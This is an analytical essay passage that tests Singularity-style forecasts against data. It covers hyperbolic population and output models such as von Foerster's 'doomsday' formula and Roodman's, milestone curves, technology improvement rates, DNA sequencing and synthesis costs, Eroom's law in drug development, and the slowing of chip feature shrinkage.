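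Spending is a poor measure of convergence because it reflects what officials and companies hope for, and the 2002 report had called for more spending. Patents are closer to actual inventions. About 31% of the roughly 6,400 US nanotechnology patents in 2002 concerned molecular biology, microbiology or drugs. Patents that mentioned the atomic force microscope, an instrument for examining surfaces at the nanoscale, rose from about 100 in 1994 to over 600 in 2003. Michelson acknowledged that such increases do not by themselves demonstrate convergence. The counts were also uncertain because the patent office had no separate category for nanotechnology until October 2004.

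The number of papers in areas where the NBIC fields overlap also clearly increased over ten years, according to Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies*. But that number can rise because every field is publishing more, so the share of overlapping papers would be more informative. How to measure convergence is still an open question. The National Academies' *Measuring Convergence in Science and Engineering* (2021) records a workshop on it, held almost two decades after the original report.

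All these measures count contacts between fields, but none compares a field's progress with what it would have been without the borrowed tools. The DNA array allows such a comparison, because a hundred exposures replaced making every strand separately. Such comparisons show large gains in particular tasks. To show that a field's overall growth rate keeps rising, they would have to cover most of its work over several rounds of borrowing.

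### Does the growth curve of computing transfer?

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who edited the European Commission's 2004 report on converging technologies, accuses believers in the Singularity of applying the curve of Moore's law to nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science. He considers this an extrapolation of an extrapolation, since nobody knows how long Moore's law will last even for chips. The law also held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it.

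One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", which can take many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people expected it to transform diagnosis at the pace of Moore's law. Nordmann replies that doctors already have more data than they can use, and that more measurements will not help much without great advances in pathology, physiology and the study of biological systems. He adds that specialists in joint projects have to trust one another's claims, so exaggerated hopes for convergence meet less resistance than they would within a single discipline.

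The best argument for expecting progress in computing to spread to other fields is that a real mechanism connects them, so forecasters need not rely on an analogy. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that more efficient technology lets people generate, develop, test and communicate ideas with less effort, and leaves them more time and energy for research. This is a sound reason to expect faster progress, but it does not imply the same growth rate in every field. Heylighen estimates that information transmission became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years. Research sped up by far less because scientists' reading speed did not increase as much.

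Nordmann's other example is a prediction that we can now roughly test. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 this would be as fast as speech. Nordmann dismissed the prediction because sending the bits took intense concentration, and because researchers knew too little about how thoughts relate to brain processes.

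In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, reached 62 and 78 words a minute with patients who could no longer speak intelligibly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. The teams implanted electrodes over or in the brain areas that control speech and used neural networks to turn the signals into text, so they did not need the full theory of thought Nordmann asked for. He was too pessimistic about what tools from computing could do for this field, but he was right about the curve, because growth slowed. The speed doubled about every 11 months from 2002 to 2006, then rose from one word a minute in 2006 to 78 in 2023, an average of one doubling every 2.7 years.

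## Attempts to fit an asymptote to human history

Most records of a single technology cover a century or less, which is short enough that an exponential and a hyperbola can look much the same. Several researchers have therefore looked for an asymptote in much longer records of human population, world economic output, and the dates of turning points since the galaxy formed. The population record is the most complete of the three, and economists have a theory of why population growth should accelerate.

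### More people, more ideas, more people

Each person has a small chance of thinking of something useful, such as a better plough, and everyone else can copy it easily. A larger population therefore has more ideas every year. Better methods produce more food, and while most people live close to subsistence, more food means more children survive. Those children have ideas too, so population growth and technological progress speed each other up.

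The economist Michael Kremer turned this loop into two equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In the notation of Sandberg, the first describes output, Y:

Y = Y0(AL)^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the population and Y0 is a constant. The exponent is below 1 because there is only so much land, so twice as many farmers produce less than twice the harvest. Kremer assumed that the population grows until output per person, Y/L, is down to the subsistence level ȳ. His second equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people who might improve it:

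dA/dt = BLA

Replacing Y with ȳL in the first equation gives L^α = (Y0/ȳ)A^(1−α), so population is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, for example, this exponent is 2, and technology that is 1% better feeds about 2% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology, which is BL. Hence

dL/dt = cL², where c = B(1−α)/α

This is the power law with r = 2, and its solution is the hyperbola L = 1/[c(t* − t)]. The asymptote depends on both links. If the population were constant, technology would grow only exponentially.

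If the theory is right, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer compared the two using estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that the rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. At that ratio, the 1960 population of three billion would have grown by about 1.6% a year, and a hyperbola through that point reaches infinity around 2024. The relation is strong mainly because population and its growth rate rose together over the last few centuries; estimates for earlier dates are partly guesses.

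Kremer's other test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had some of the simplest technology known, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This order matches his prediction, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate.

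### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, found the same hyperbola more than thirty years before Kremer. In *Doomsday* (1960), they started from the S-curve that fruit flies follow in a milk bottle, where crowding slows growth. They argued that people, unlike flies, can communicate, so a large population can act as a coalition against nature and its growth rate might rise with its size.

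They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and estimated k from 24 figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The result was 0.990 ± 0.009, which corresponds to r = 2.01. The full formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the choice of day was a joke. The fit had an error of 5.5 years in either direction, so it could not have identified even the year.

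| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

Demographers disliked the paper. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was wrong for three decades, because the population stayed slightly ahead of the formula, as Stuart Umpleby pointed out in his 1987 note *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern says the population fell behind in about 1993, and the formula gives 1994.

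After that, the formula and the actual population diverged quickly, because the formula's doubling time is about half the time left until the asymptote. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that to match the formula, the population would have had to double every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Early critics had objected that the doubling time could never be shorter than a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time fell below even this generous limit in about May 2025.

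Most of the articles from autumn 2026 treated von Foerster's paper as a famous failed prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth. Von Foerster's paper supports this reading, as it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to slightly more than two children. *Time* had also reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population. His formula was therefore a conditional forecast, and people did start having smaller families, though no central mechanism made them.

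A more serious weakness is at the early end of the curve, where the formula gives 95 million people for AD 1, while estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million. The close fit over two thousand years, with a typical deviation of 7%, therefore depended on early figures that few historians would accept today.

### Why population left the curve

The world population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," Cohen says of him in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

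More food stopped leading to more people, which broke Kremer's loop. Harvests kept growing, but as people became richer and better educated and more of their children survived, they chose to have fewer children. Kremer had allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. More people may still produce more ideas, but better technology now raises incomes instead of population.

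The effect of population on technology can also weaken. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population growth speeds up technological growth only until the population reaches a certain size. After that, technology grows at a constant rate. If natural resources last, population growth then becomes double exponential and stays finite. If they run out first, the population levels off and probably declines.

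Heylighen still defends the hyperbola. In his view, parents have switched from having many children to investing heavily in a few, and better-educated people contribute more to technology, which makes up for their smaller numbers. He extrapolates to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as people and the internet forming a "global brain". His argument could support an asymptote in technology but not in population, and it requires the contribution per person to rise fast enough to offset the slower growth in population.

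Fits to more recent population data give later dates than von Foerster's. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fits a hyperbola with an asymptote in 2044. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* uses data up to 2020 and gets 2084. Its data end 62 years later than von Foerster's and its asymptote is 57 years later, so the predicted date has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. Even this curve is too steep, because it implies growth of about 120 million people in the first year after 2020, while the actual increase has averaged 75 million a year.

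### World output as the measure

If technology now makes people richer instead of more numerous, total output is a better measure than population. Output could also accelerate without population growth. Sandberg presents a model in which research depends on capital (machines and buildings) as well as people. The speed of technological progress is proportional to capital to the power β times technology to the power θ. If part of output goes into new capital and β + θ is above 1, growth can reach infinity with a constant population. Sandberg adds that artificial intelligence or brain emulation would make extremely rapid growth likely because minds could then be copied. Higher output would again lead to more researchers, restoring the link between output and population that failed in the 1960s.

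World output has also fallen below its fitted hyperbola so far. Nielsen's fit to GDP over the last two thousand years reaches infinity in 1979. He writes that growth has been moving to slower paths since about 1950 but is still close to the historical curve. That closeness is hard to reconcile with a curve that reached infinity decades before he wrote.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits data up to 2018 and puts the asymptote in 2048, with an error of 0.4 years. Its curve has the form 1/(t* − t)², whose growth rate is 2/(t* − t), so world output should have been growing by 7.2% a year in 2018. The actual rate was about 3%. The paper reports a predicted rate of about 3.6%, a much closer match, because it omits a factor of two when calculating growth from the curve. The 0.4-year error measures only how precisely the asymptote can be dated if the hyperbola is correct.

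David Roodman addressed some of this uncertainty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by adding random shocks to the power law. Growth in each period has a predictable part, which depends on the size of the economy, and an unpredictable part. Wars, epidemics and lucky inventions can therefore push the economy off its expected path for a long time without refuting the model. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated many possible futures. Bad shocks delay the explosion and good ones bring it forward, so its date varies between simulations, with a median of 2047.

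The shocks make the model harder to refute, but it still fits the last two centuries poorly. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower in recent decades. Roodman treated shocks in different periods as independent, so long stretches of surprisingly fast or slow growth suggest that the model leaves something out. He regarded the predicted infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard models imply, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion could turn into a collapse.

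### Hanson's exponential periods

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson explained the same acceleration without a hyperbola, dividing two million years of world output into three periods, each with its own constant growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has yet to reach because the model's transition from farming to industry is gradual.

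Output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, in each of the hunting and farming periods, and it grew more than a hundred times as fast in each new period as in the last. Hanson took this as a weak hint that another period might begin within a century, with growth that would be extraordinarily fast but finite and a doubling time measured in days.

His pattern leads to an asymptote if it continues forever. Eight doublings take about 1.8 million years under hunting, 7,300 years under farming and 50 years under industry. If every later period also lasted eight doublings and was at least a hundred times as fast as the one before, the total length of all the periods would be finite. But there have been only two transitions, which is very little evidence for an endless series.

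The two theories differ most for the centuries before industry, when Hanson's model has a constant growth rate and the hyperbola has a rising one. Most people lived near subsistence then, so population is a reasonable substitute for output. Between AD 1 and 1500, von Foerster's formula implies 3.8-fold growth and Hanson's farming period implies 3.1-fold. The estimates collected by the Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million people for AD 1 and from 425 to 540 million for 1500, so growth could have been anywhere from almost zero to slightly more than threefold. Only Hanson's figure falls within that range, which slightly favours his model, but the data are too poor for this to be strong evidence.

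Nielsen disagrees and argues that the data rule out separate periods. He plots 1/N instead of N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line:

1/N = 8.724 − 0.004267t

with N in billions and t in years AD. The historical data lie close to the line, without a bend at the Industrial Revolution. But such a plot hides recent changes. The difference between four billion and eight billion people is less than 2% of the line's height at AD 1. At that date the line itself gives only 115 million people, well below the lowest of the collected estimates.

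Recent growth does not settle the matter either. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by about 3% a year since. But a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, and Hanson's industrial period requires it to rise towards 11%.

### Plots of milestones

Population and output figures cover only human history. Kurzweil wanted to show that acceleration began long before humans existed, so in 2005 he plotted the time between major events against how long ago they happened. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer.

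His data came largely from Theodore Modis, who had collected timelines from encyclopaedias, museums and individual scientists. Modis grouped events that lay close together, averaged their dates, and called the results canonical milestones. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* prints a version with 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet. Averaging gave some of them odd dates, such as 54.6 million years ago for the extinction of the dinosaurs, which happened 66 million years ago. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

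Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term social change, later fitted both lists. He took one divided by the interval between milestones as the number of milestones per year, and found:

- Modis and Kurzweil: 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov: 1.886/(2027 − t)

In both formulas, each interval between milestones takes up about half the time left until the asymptote, so infinitely many milestones would fit into a finite time.

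The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the intervals range from billions of years to a few decades, and on logarithmic axes almost any list with shrinking intervals will lie near a straight line. There is also no rule for what counts as one milestone. Modis counts the domestication of fire and techniques for starting it as separate milestones, but combines the invention of zero and the fall of Rome into one.

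### The objection that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly set out the best-known objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium. It builds on a graph by the journalist Kevin Drum, who extended Kurzweil's line, which had stopped about thirty years before the present. The extended line required new milestones every few months, then every few days, so the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly argued that the same graph drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800.

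Kelly is right about the way the graph is drawn. Its horizontal axis measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the present is infinitely far to the right. If the intervals between events are proportional to the events' age, they shrink to zero at the date the graph is drawn, whatever that date is. But Kelly attributes this to exponential growth, whereas a straight line on two logarithmic axes represents a power law. Korotayev's method does not automatically place the asymptote at the present, because it estimates the asymptote's date from the data.

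The short lists of events in the table show how much of the objection remains. The first contains the last nine of Modis's milestones. The second keeps the first five of these and adds four events that an educated European in 1800 might have chosen.

| List made in 2000 | Years to next event | List made in 1800 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, 9000 BC | 6,093 | Agriculture, 9000 BC | 6,093 |
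| Wheel and writing, 2907 BC | 2,470 | Wheel and writing, 2907 BC | 2,470 |
| Democracy, 437 BC | 997 | Democracy, 437 BC | 997 |
| Zero and the fall of Rome, 560 | 901 | Zero and the fall of Rome, 560 | 901 |
| Renaissance, 1461 | 314 | Renaissance, 1461 | 226 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 | Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | 78 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 | Watt's steam engine, 1765 | 24 |
| DNA and the transistor, 1950 | 45 | French Revolution, 1789 | 11 |
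| Internet and genome sequencing, 1995 | | Volta's battery, 1800 | |

A fit that assumes the intervals between events shrink linearly to zero at an unknown date, and that minimises percentage errors, puts the asymptote for the first list in 2027, close to Korotayev's results. Someone in 1800 who used only the first list's events up to 1775 would have got about 2100, so the asymptote does not automatically fall on the date when the line is fitted. But the second list puts the asymptote in 1808, and its points fit their line slightly better than the first list's do.

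The four later events in the second list were chosen to make this point, but none of them would have seemed a strange choice at the time. People remember more events from their own century than from earlier ones, and consider them more important. Later compilers will drop most of those events or merge them, as Modis did when he combined steam engines and the political revolutions of the time into a single milestone. The intervals between events in a list therefore tend to shrink towards the date it was made, even if the true rate of change is constant. Modis averaged many timelines, but this does not remove the bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time.

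The date of the asymptote also depends on the method of fitting. Minimising errors in years instead of percentages lets the ancient intervals dominate the fit and moves the first list's asymptote to 1926, which is earlier than two of the events on the list.

### The defenders' reply

Modis and Panov made their lists separately, yet their asymptotes are only two years apart and close to von Foerster's date. This agreement makes it less likely that one author's taste produced the result, but it does not remove a bias that both authors share. World population also no longer follows the curve that seemed to confirm the date.

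The agreement is also fragile. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* refitted both lists and got 2058 ± 18 for Modis's milestones and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. Part of the difference from Korotayev's results seems to come from a dating mistake. The paper counts Modis's milestones back from 2020, which puts the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970. Counting from 2000 puts them in 1950, much nearer the true dates of 1947 and 1953, and moves the asymptote to 2038, still 22 years after the date from Panov's list. The paper stresses that such dates depend strongly on where the data end.

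The paper derives the milestone curve from the TAP equation, in which each new milestone is a combination of earlier ones. This gives a possible mechanism, but the success rate of combinations comes from the same milestones that the model is supposed to explain. The paper also separates two patterns that other writers have treated as one. Population itself follows a hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate does, so their total number grows much more slowly, as a logarithm of 1/(t* − t).

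The paper then argues that real history has no singularity because it consists of separate events. Stepping from one milestone to the next, it forecasts new ones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after its own asymptote of 2058. But the intervals in this forecast are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds as long as the one before. If they continued to shrink at this rate indefinitely, they would add up to about 133 years, and the model would reach infinitely many milestones around 2103. The model therefore still has an asymptote, 45 years later than the original one.

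Korotayev and Modis both accept the curve but expect a slowdown, and Modis treats the present as the middle of an S-curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* replies that the fitted date cannot predict when a slowdown will come, because the equations contain nothing that would cause one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the asymptote as a deadline, though if growth follows the curve until it slows, the slowdown must still come before the asymptote.

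Korotayev's formula for Modis's list can soon be tested directly. It predicts new milestones, each comparable to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, at a rate of about one a year in November 2026 and one every three months by the middle of 2028. Supporters could probably reach those rates by counting new AI systems as milestones, since the method has no rule for excluding them.

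## Measured progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

The price of sequencing a genome and the distance between two wires on a chip can be measured, whereas a list of milestones depends on what its compiler counts. Such measurements make it possible to test the first step of Kurzweil's argument, that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics each improve exponentially. They also show how fast each field improves, which matters because performance that doubles every year and performance that doubles every generation are both growing exponentially.

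### Rates of improvement across technologies

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT News that he began measuring other technologies because many were not keeping up with Moore's law. His group defines a technology by the job it does and the knowledge it uses, so sending data through optical fibre and sending it by radio count as separate technologies. It then chooses a measure of performance, keeps only the results that broke the previous record, and fits an exponential proportional to e^(Kt), where t is in years and K is the yearly rate of improvement. Performance doubles every 0.693/K years. Because growth compounds continuously, a K of 65% means performance rises by 92% in a year.

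Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined 28 technologies and found that an exponential fitted all of them well. The rates appear in a table by Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*. They run from 3.1% to 65.1% a year, with a median of about 15%, or one doubling every four and a half years. These are the extremes and some technologies close to the three fields:

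| Technology | K per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 years |
| Processors | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 years |
| Photolithography (printing chip patterns with light) | 24.0% | 2.9 years |
| Camera sensitivity | 15.6% | 4.4 years |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 9.9 years |
| Milling machines | 3.4% | 20 years |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 years |

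Sequencing and photolithography are both in the faster-improving half of the 28 technologies. Robotics is not on the list, but several robot components are, and the mechanical ones are at the bottom.

A good exponential fit over several decades can hide long interruptions in progress. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 plateaus in 11 records, and many of the plateaus lasted decades. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. AI Impacts judged the plateaus by eye, and some of the records came from its own search for sudden jumps, which would tend to turn up records of uneven progress.

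Few technologies have decades of performance data, and software and clinical medicine have hardly any. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* therefore infers improvement rates from patents, for 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the US patents it examined. The method measures how often a technology's patents lie on the chains of citations that link other patents. In earlier work on 30 technologies with known improvement rates, a similar measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate.

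The average estimated rate of improvement is 19% a year, and more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5%. Semiconductor devices improve by 42.6%, pharmaceuticals by 7.1%, and enzyme methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules by 5.6%. The 20 fastest technologies all involve software, led by network management at 229%. The 229% estimate is an extrapolation, more than three times the fastest rate measured in Magee's table.

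Individual estimates can be far off. The patent method gives 8.8% for electric motors and 14.0% for combustion engines, against measured rates of 3.1% and 5.7%. For magnetic storage it gives 19.5%, against a measured 31.9%. The categories do not match exactly, but an error of a factor of two or three seems possible for any single technology.

The link between patent citations and improvement rates is evidence for convergence, because a central patent connects many lines of invention. Technologies that draw on many others seem to improve faster, but the link does not show that their improvement rate, K, keeps rising. Inventors may also simply cite fast-moving fields more often. The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates.

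### The cost of reading DNA

The best record in genetics comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked sequencing costs from 2001 to 2022 at the centres it funded. It estimated the cost of a genome by scaling up the cost of reading a million DNA letters, or bases, to a genome of three billion, rather than by pricing actual genomes.

Because the DNA fragments must overlap, a sequencing machine reads each position several times. NHGRI assumed six readings for the older machines and 30 for most of the newer ones, which read shorter fragments. The costs in the table come from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

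| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to January 2015 | $7,743 | $3,970 | 40 months |
| January 2015 to May 2022 | $3,970 | $525 | 30 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 63 months |

The last two rows overlap because the cost fell by two-thirds in a single quarter of 2015, when a new high-volume Illumina machine came into use. Including this drop gives a halving time of two and a half years, while starting just after it gives more than five. Costs also rose in some quarters, so halving times calculated over short periods are not very reliable.

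Over the whole period the cost halved every 14 months on average, which is faster than Moore's law. But it did not fall at that rate in any part of the record, and in October 2011 it was about 33 times lower than a steady decline at the average rate would have made it. Extending the trend from October 2001 to October 2007 gives a cost of $1.3 million in October 2011, when the actual cost was below $8,000. Extending the trend from October 2007 to October 2011 gives a one-dollar genome in early 2017, when the actual cost was about $1,000.

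A change of technology caused the sudden fall in sequencing costs. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the figures up to October 2007 come from the older chemistry of the original genome project, and the later ones from machines that read many more fragments in parallel. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost per base fell about 4,400-fold, but the cost per genome fell only about 920-fold because the newer method used more readings per genome.

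The official series had not advanced beyond 2022 when Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* was archived in November 2026. Newer prices are manufacturers' claims:

- Illumina claimed a genome for as little as $200 as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics.
- Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) advertises a genome for less than $100.
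- PacBio's Revio, which reads much longer fragments, costs around $1,000 per genome, according to Biocompare.

Sequencing machines are still becoming more powerful. Future Timeline (2026) describes one from the company Element that can produce up to 10 billion reads in a run.

These prices are hard to compare with the official record because NHGRI included labour, equipment and overheads, whereas manufacturers often quote only the cost of chemicals and other supplies. NHGRI warns that institutions and companies count costs differently. But even if sequencing a genome really did cost $100 in September 2024, the cost would have halved only every 29 months since October 2015, more slowly than before the burst.

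Sequencing data also give only partial support to Kurzweil's idea that cheaper technology attracts money, which then speeds up progress. Illumina's yearly revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2011 to $4.5 billion in 2021, so cheap sequencing attracted money. Yet sequencing costs fell much more slowly in that decade than in the four years before it. Weak competition may be part of the reason, since a sequencing centre's costs include its supplier's profit.

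Successive S-curves describe the fall in sequencing costs better than a single exponential does. A hyperbola or a double exponential would require the halving time to keep getting shorter, but it fell from 20 months to 5 and then rose to 40. The data cannot rule out another rapid drop, because costs up to October 2007 showed no sign of the last one.

### Writing DNA

Making DNA to order has become cheaper too, but much more slowly. A synthetic gene cost roughly $10 per base around 2000, $1 in 2007 and 7 to 9 cents by about 2018, according to company price lists and surveys by the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson. The price halved roughly every two years until 2007, then roughly every three years until about 2018. List prices changed little after that.

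The chemistry explains some of the difference. A synthesiser builds a DNA strand one base at a time, and a small share of the strands fails at each step. If 99.5% succeed each time, 37% are complete after 200 bases, but less than 1% after 1,000. Manufacturers therefore make short pieces, join them into genes and check the result for errors. Printing many different strands on one chip saves chemicals but does not remove this limit on length. Enzymes may eventually build longer strands.

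At 9 cents per base, writing the three billion bases of a human genome would cost $270 million, not counting assembly. This is about half a million times the $525 it cost to read a genome in 2022. Cheap sequencing lets biologists observe life on a huge scale, but engineering it also requires writing DNA, and the exponential fall in the price of writing has slowed. Two or three rough prices are too few to show where the price will level off, or whether enzymatic synthesis will start a new exponential decline.

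### From genomes to treatments

Cheaper sequencing expanded research. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand estimate that the HapMap project, which studied human genetic variation in the early 2000s, would have needed more than $2.5 billion to sequence the whole genomes of the more than 250 people it sampled. The researchers had to read selected parts of the genome instead. At the 2022 cost per genome, sequencing 250 people would cost about $130,000. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand also report that later studies linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to human traits. These links are only statistical associations, and biologists still understand few of the mechanisms behind them.

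Drug development, by contrast, became less efficient. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this trend "Eroom's law", which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

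Over the same decades, chemists learned to make candidate molecules hundreds of times as fast, and robots tested them against disease proteins at a fraction of the earlier cost. Scannell and colleagues proposed several reasons why these advances did not help drug research more. A new drug has to beat all the good drugs already on the market, many of which are now cheap. Regulators demand more evidence after each harmful drug, and companies tended to hire and spend more when they were making money. Companies also relied too heavily on testing large numbers of molecules against a single protein, although a molecule that works in a dish often fails in a patient.

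Eroom's law measures research efficiency, not the quality of medicines, so it is consistent with the estimate that pharmaceuticals improve by 7% a year. But it contradicts the assumption that faster tools must lead to faster progress in the field that uses them. Human trials may be the bottleneck, as testing is in Weitzman's model.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. US regulators approved an average of about 23 new drugs a year in 2001–2010 and about 46 in 2015–2024. Annual research spending by members of the main American industry association also roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation, from about $50 billion in 2010 to about $100 billion in the early 2020s. After adjusting for inflation, approvals per dollar have probably risen somewhat, but the rise is tiny compared with the earlier 80-fold fall. Many of the recent drugs are for rare diseases, which often need smaller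 trials, so the number of approvals may overstate the recovery.

Genetics has probably improved drug development. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. This is a benefit of cheap sequencing, but the success rate cannot rise above 100%, so better targets cannot accelerate drug discovery indefinitely.

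Some treatments now reach patients much faster. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor designed for his own mutation, about six months after work on it began. His disease was severe, and the editor had to reach only the liver, the easiest organ for such treatments. A treatment for a common disease with many genetic causes would still need large trials lasting years.

Agriculture provides a longer record of applied genetics. US farmers adopted hybrid corn from the 1930s and genetically modified corn from the 1990s. Barry and colleagues estimate that hybrid corn yields improved by 1.2 to 2.4% a year over about three decades, enough to double them every 29 to 58 years. Without genetic modification, yields might have grown more slowly or costs might have been higher, but even with it, yields improved far more slowly than sequencing.

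Progress in genetics does not follow a single curve. DNA sequencing improved in a burst, the cost of DNA synthesis fell at a slowing rate, crop yields grew exponentially at a low rate, and the number of drugs per dollar fell exponentially for 60 years before levelling off. The recovery since 2010 is too short to show whether drug discovery has started to grow exponentially or researchers have only found an easier set of diseases to treat.

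### Has technology shrunk as Kurzweil predicted?

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold per decade in each linear dimension, and that at this rate most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. This rate is essentially Moore's law expressed as a length. If the number of transistors on a given area doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade, so the distance between them shrinks by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In his 2005 book he used a slower rate of about fourfold per decade.

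This can be checked using the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the finest repeated pattern on a chip. The marketing names of chip generations are useless for this. In 2001 the leading generation of memory chips had a half-pitch of 130 nanometres, and its name still matched that length. The table projects both of Kurzweil's rates forward from there and compares the results with approximate measurements.

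| Year | 5.6-fold per decade | Fourfold per decade | Smallest half-pitch in mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 nm | 130 nm | 130 nm (working memory) |
| 2011 | 23 nm | 33 nm | about 20 nm (flash memory) |
| 2021 | 4.1 nm | 8.1 nm | about 14 nm (processors) |
| 2026 | 1.8 nm | 4.1 nm | about 11 nm (processors) |

The forecast was fairly accurate for ten years. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, was slightly ahead of it in 2011. Over the next 15 years, the smallest half-pitch shrank by less than half, so it is now about six times what the faster rate implies and almost three times what the slower one implies.

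Transistors have moved closer together more slowly than wires have. The gates that switch neighbouring transistors on and off were about 320 nanometres apart on Intel's processors in 2001 and are about 48 nanometres apart on chips that TSMC sells as "3-nanometre". The distance has therefore shrunk little more than twofold per decade. TSMC claims only about 15% more transistors per area for its 2-nanometre generation, which would shorten the average distance between them by about 7%.

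The physics of light sets one limit. In a single exposure, a chip-printing machine can produce a half-pitch of

c × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and c cannot fall below 0.25. Manufacturers used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres for the 130-nanometre generation and now use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres for the finest patterns. The newest machines have an NA of 0.55, which gives a theoretical minimum of 6.1 nanometres. Their maker, ASML, quotes 8 nanometres in practice. Several exposures can produce finer patterns, but each one adds cost and a chance of error.

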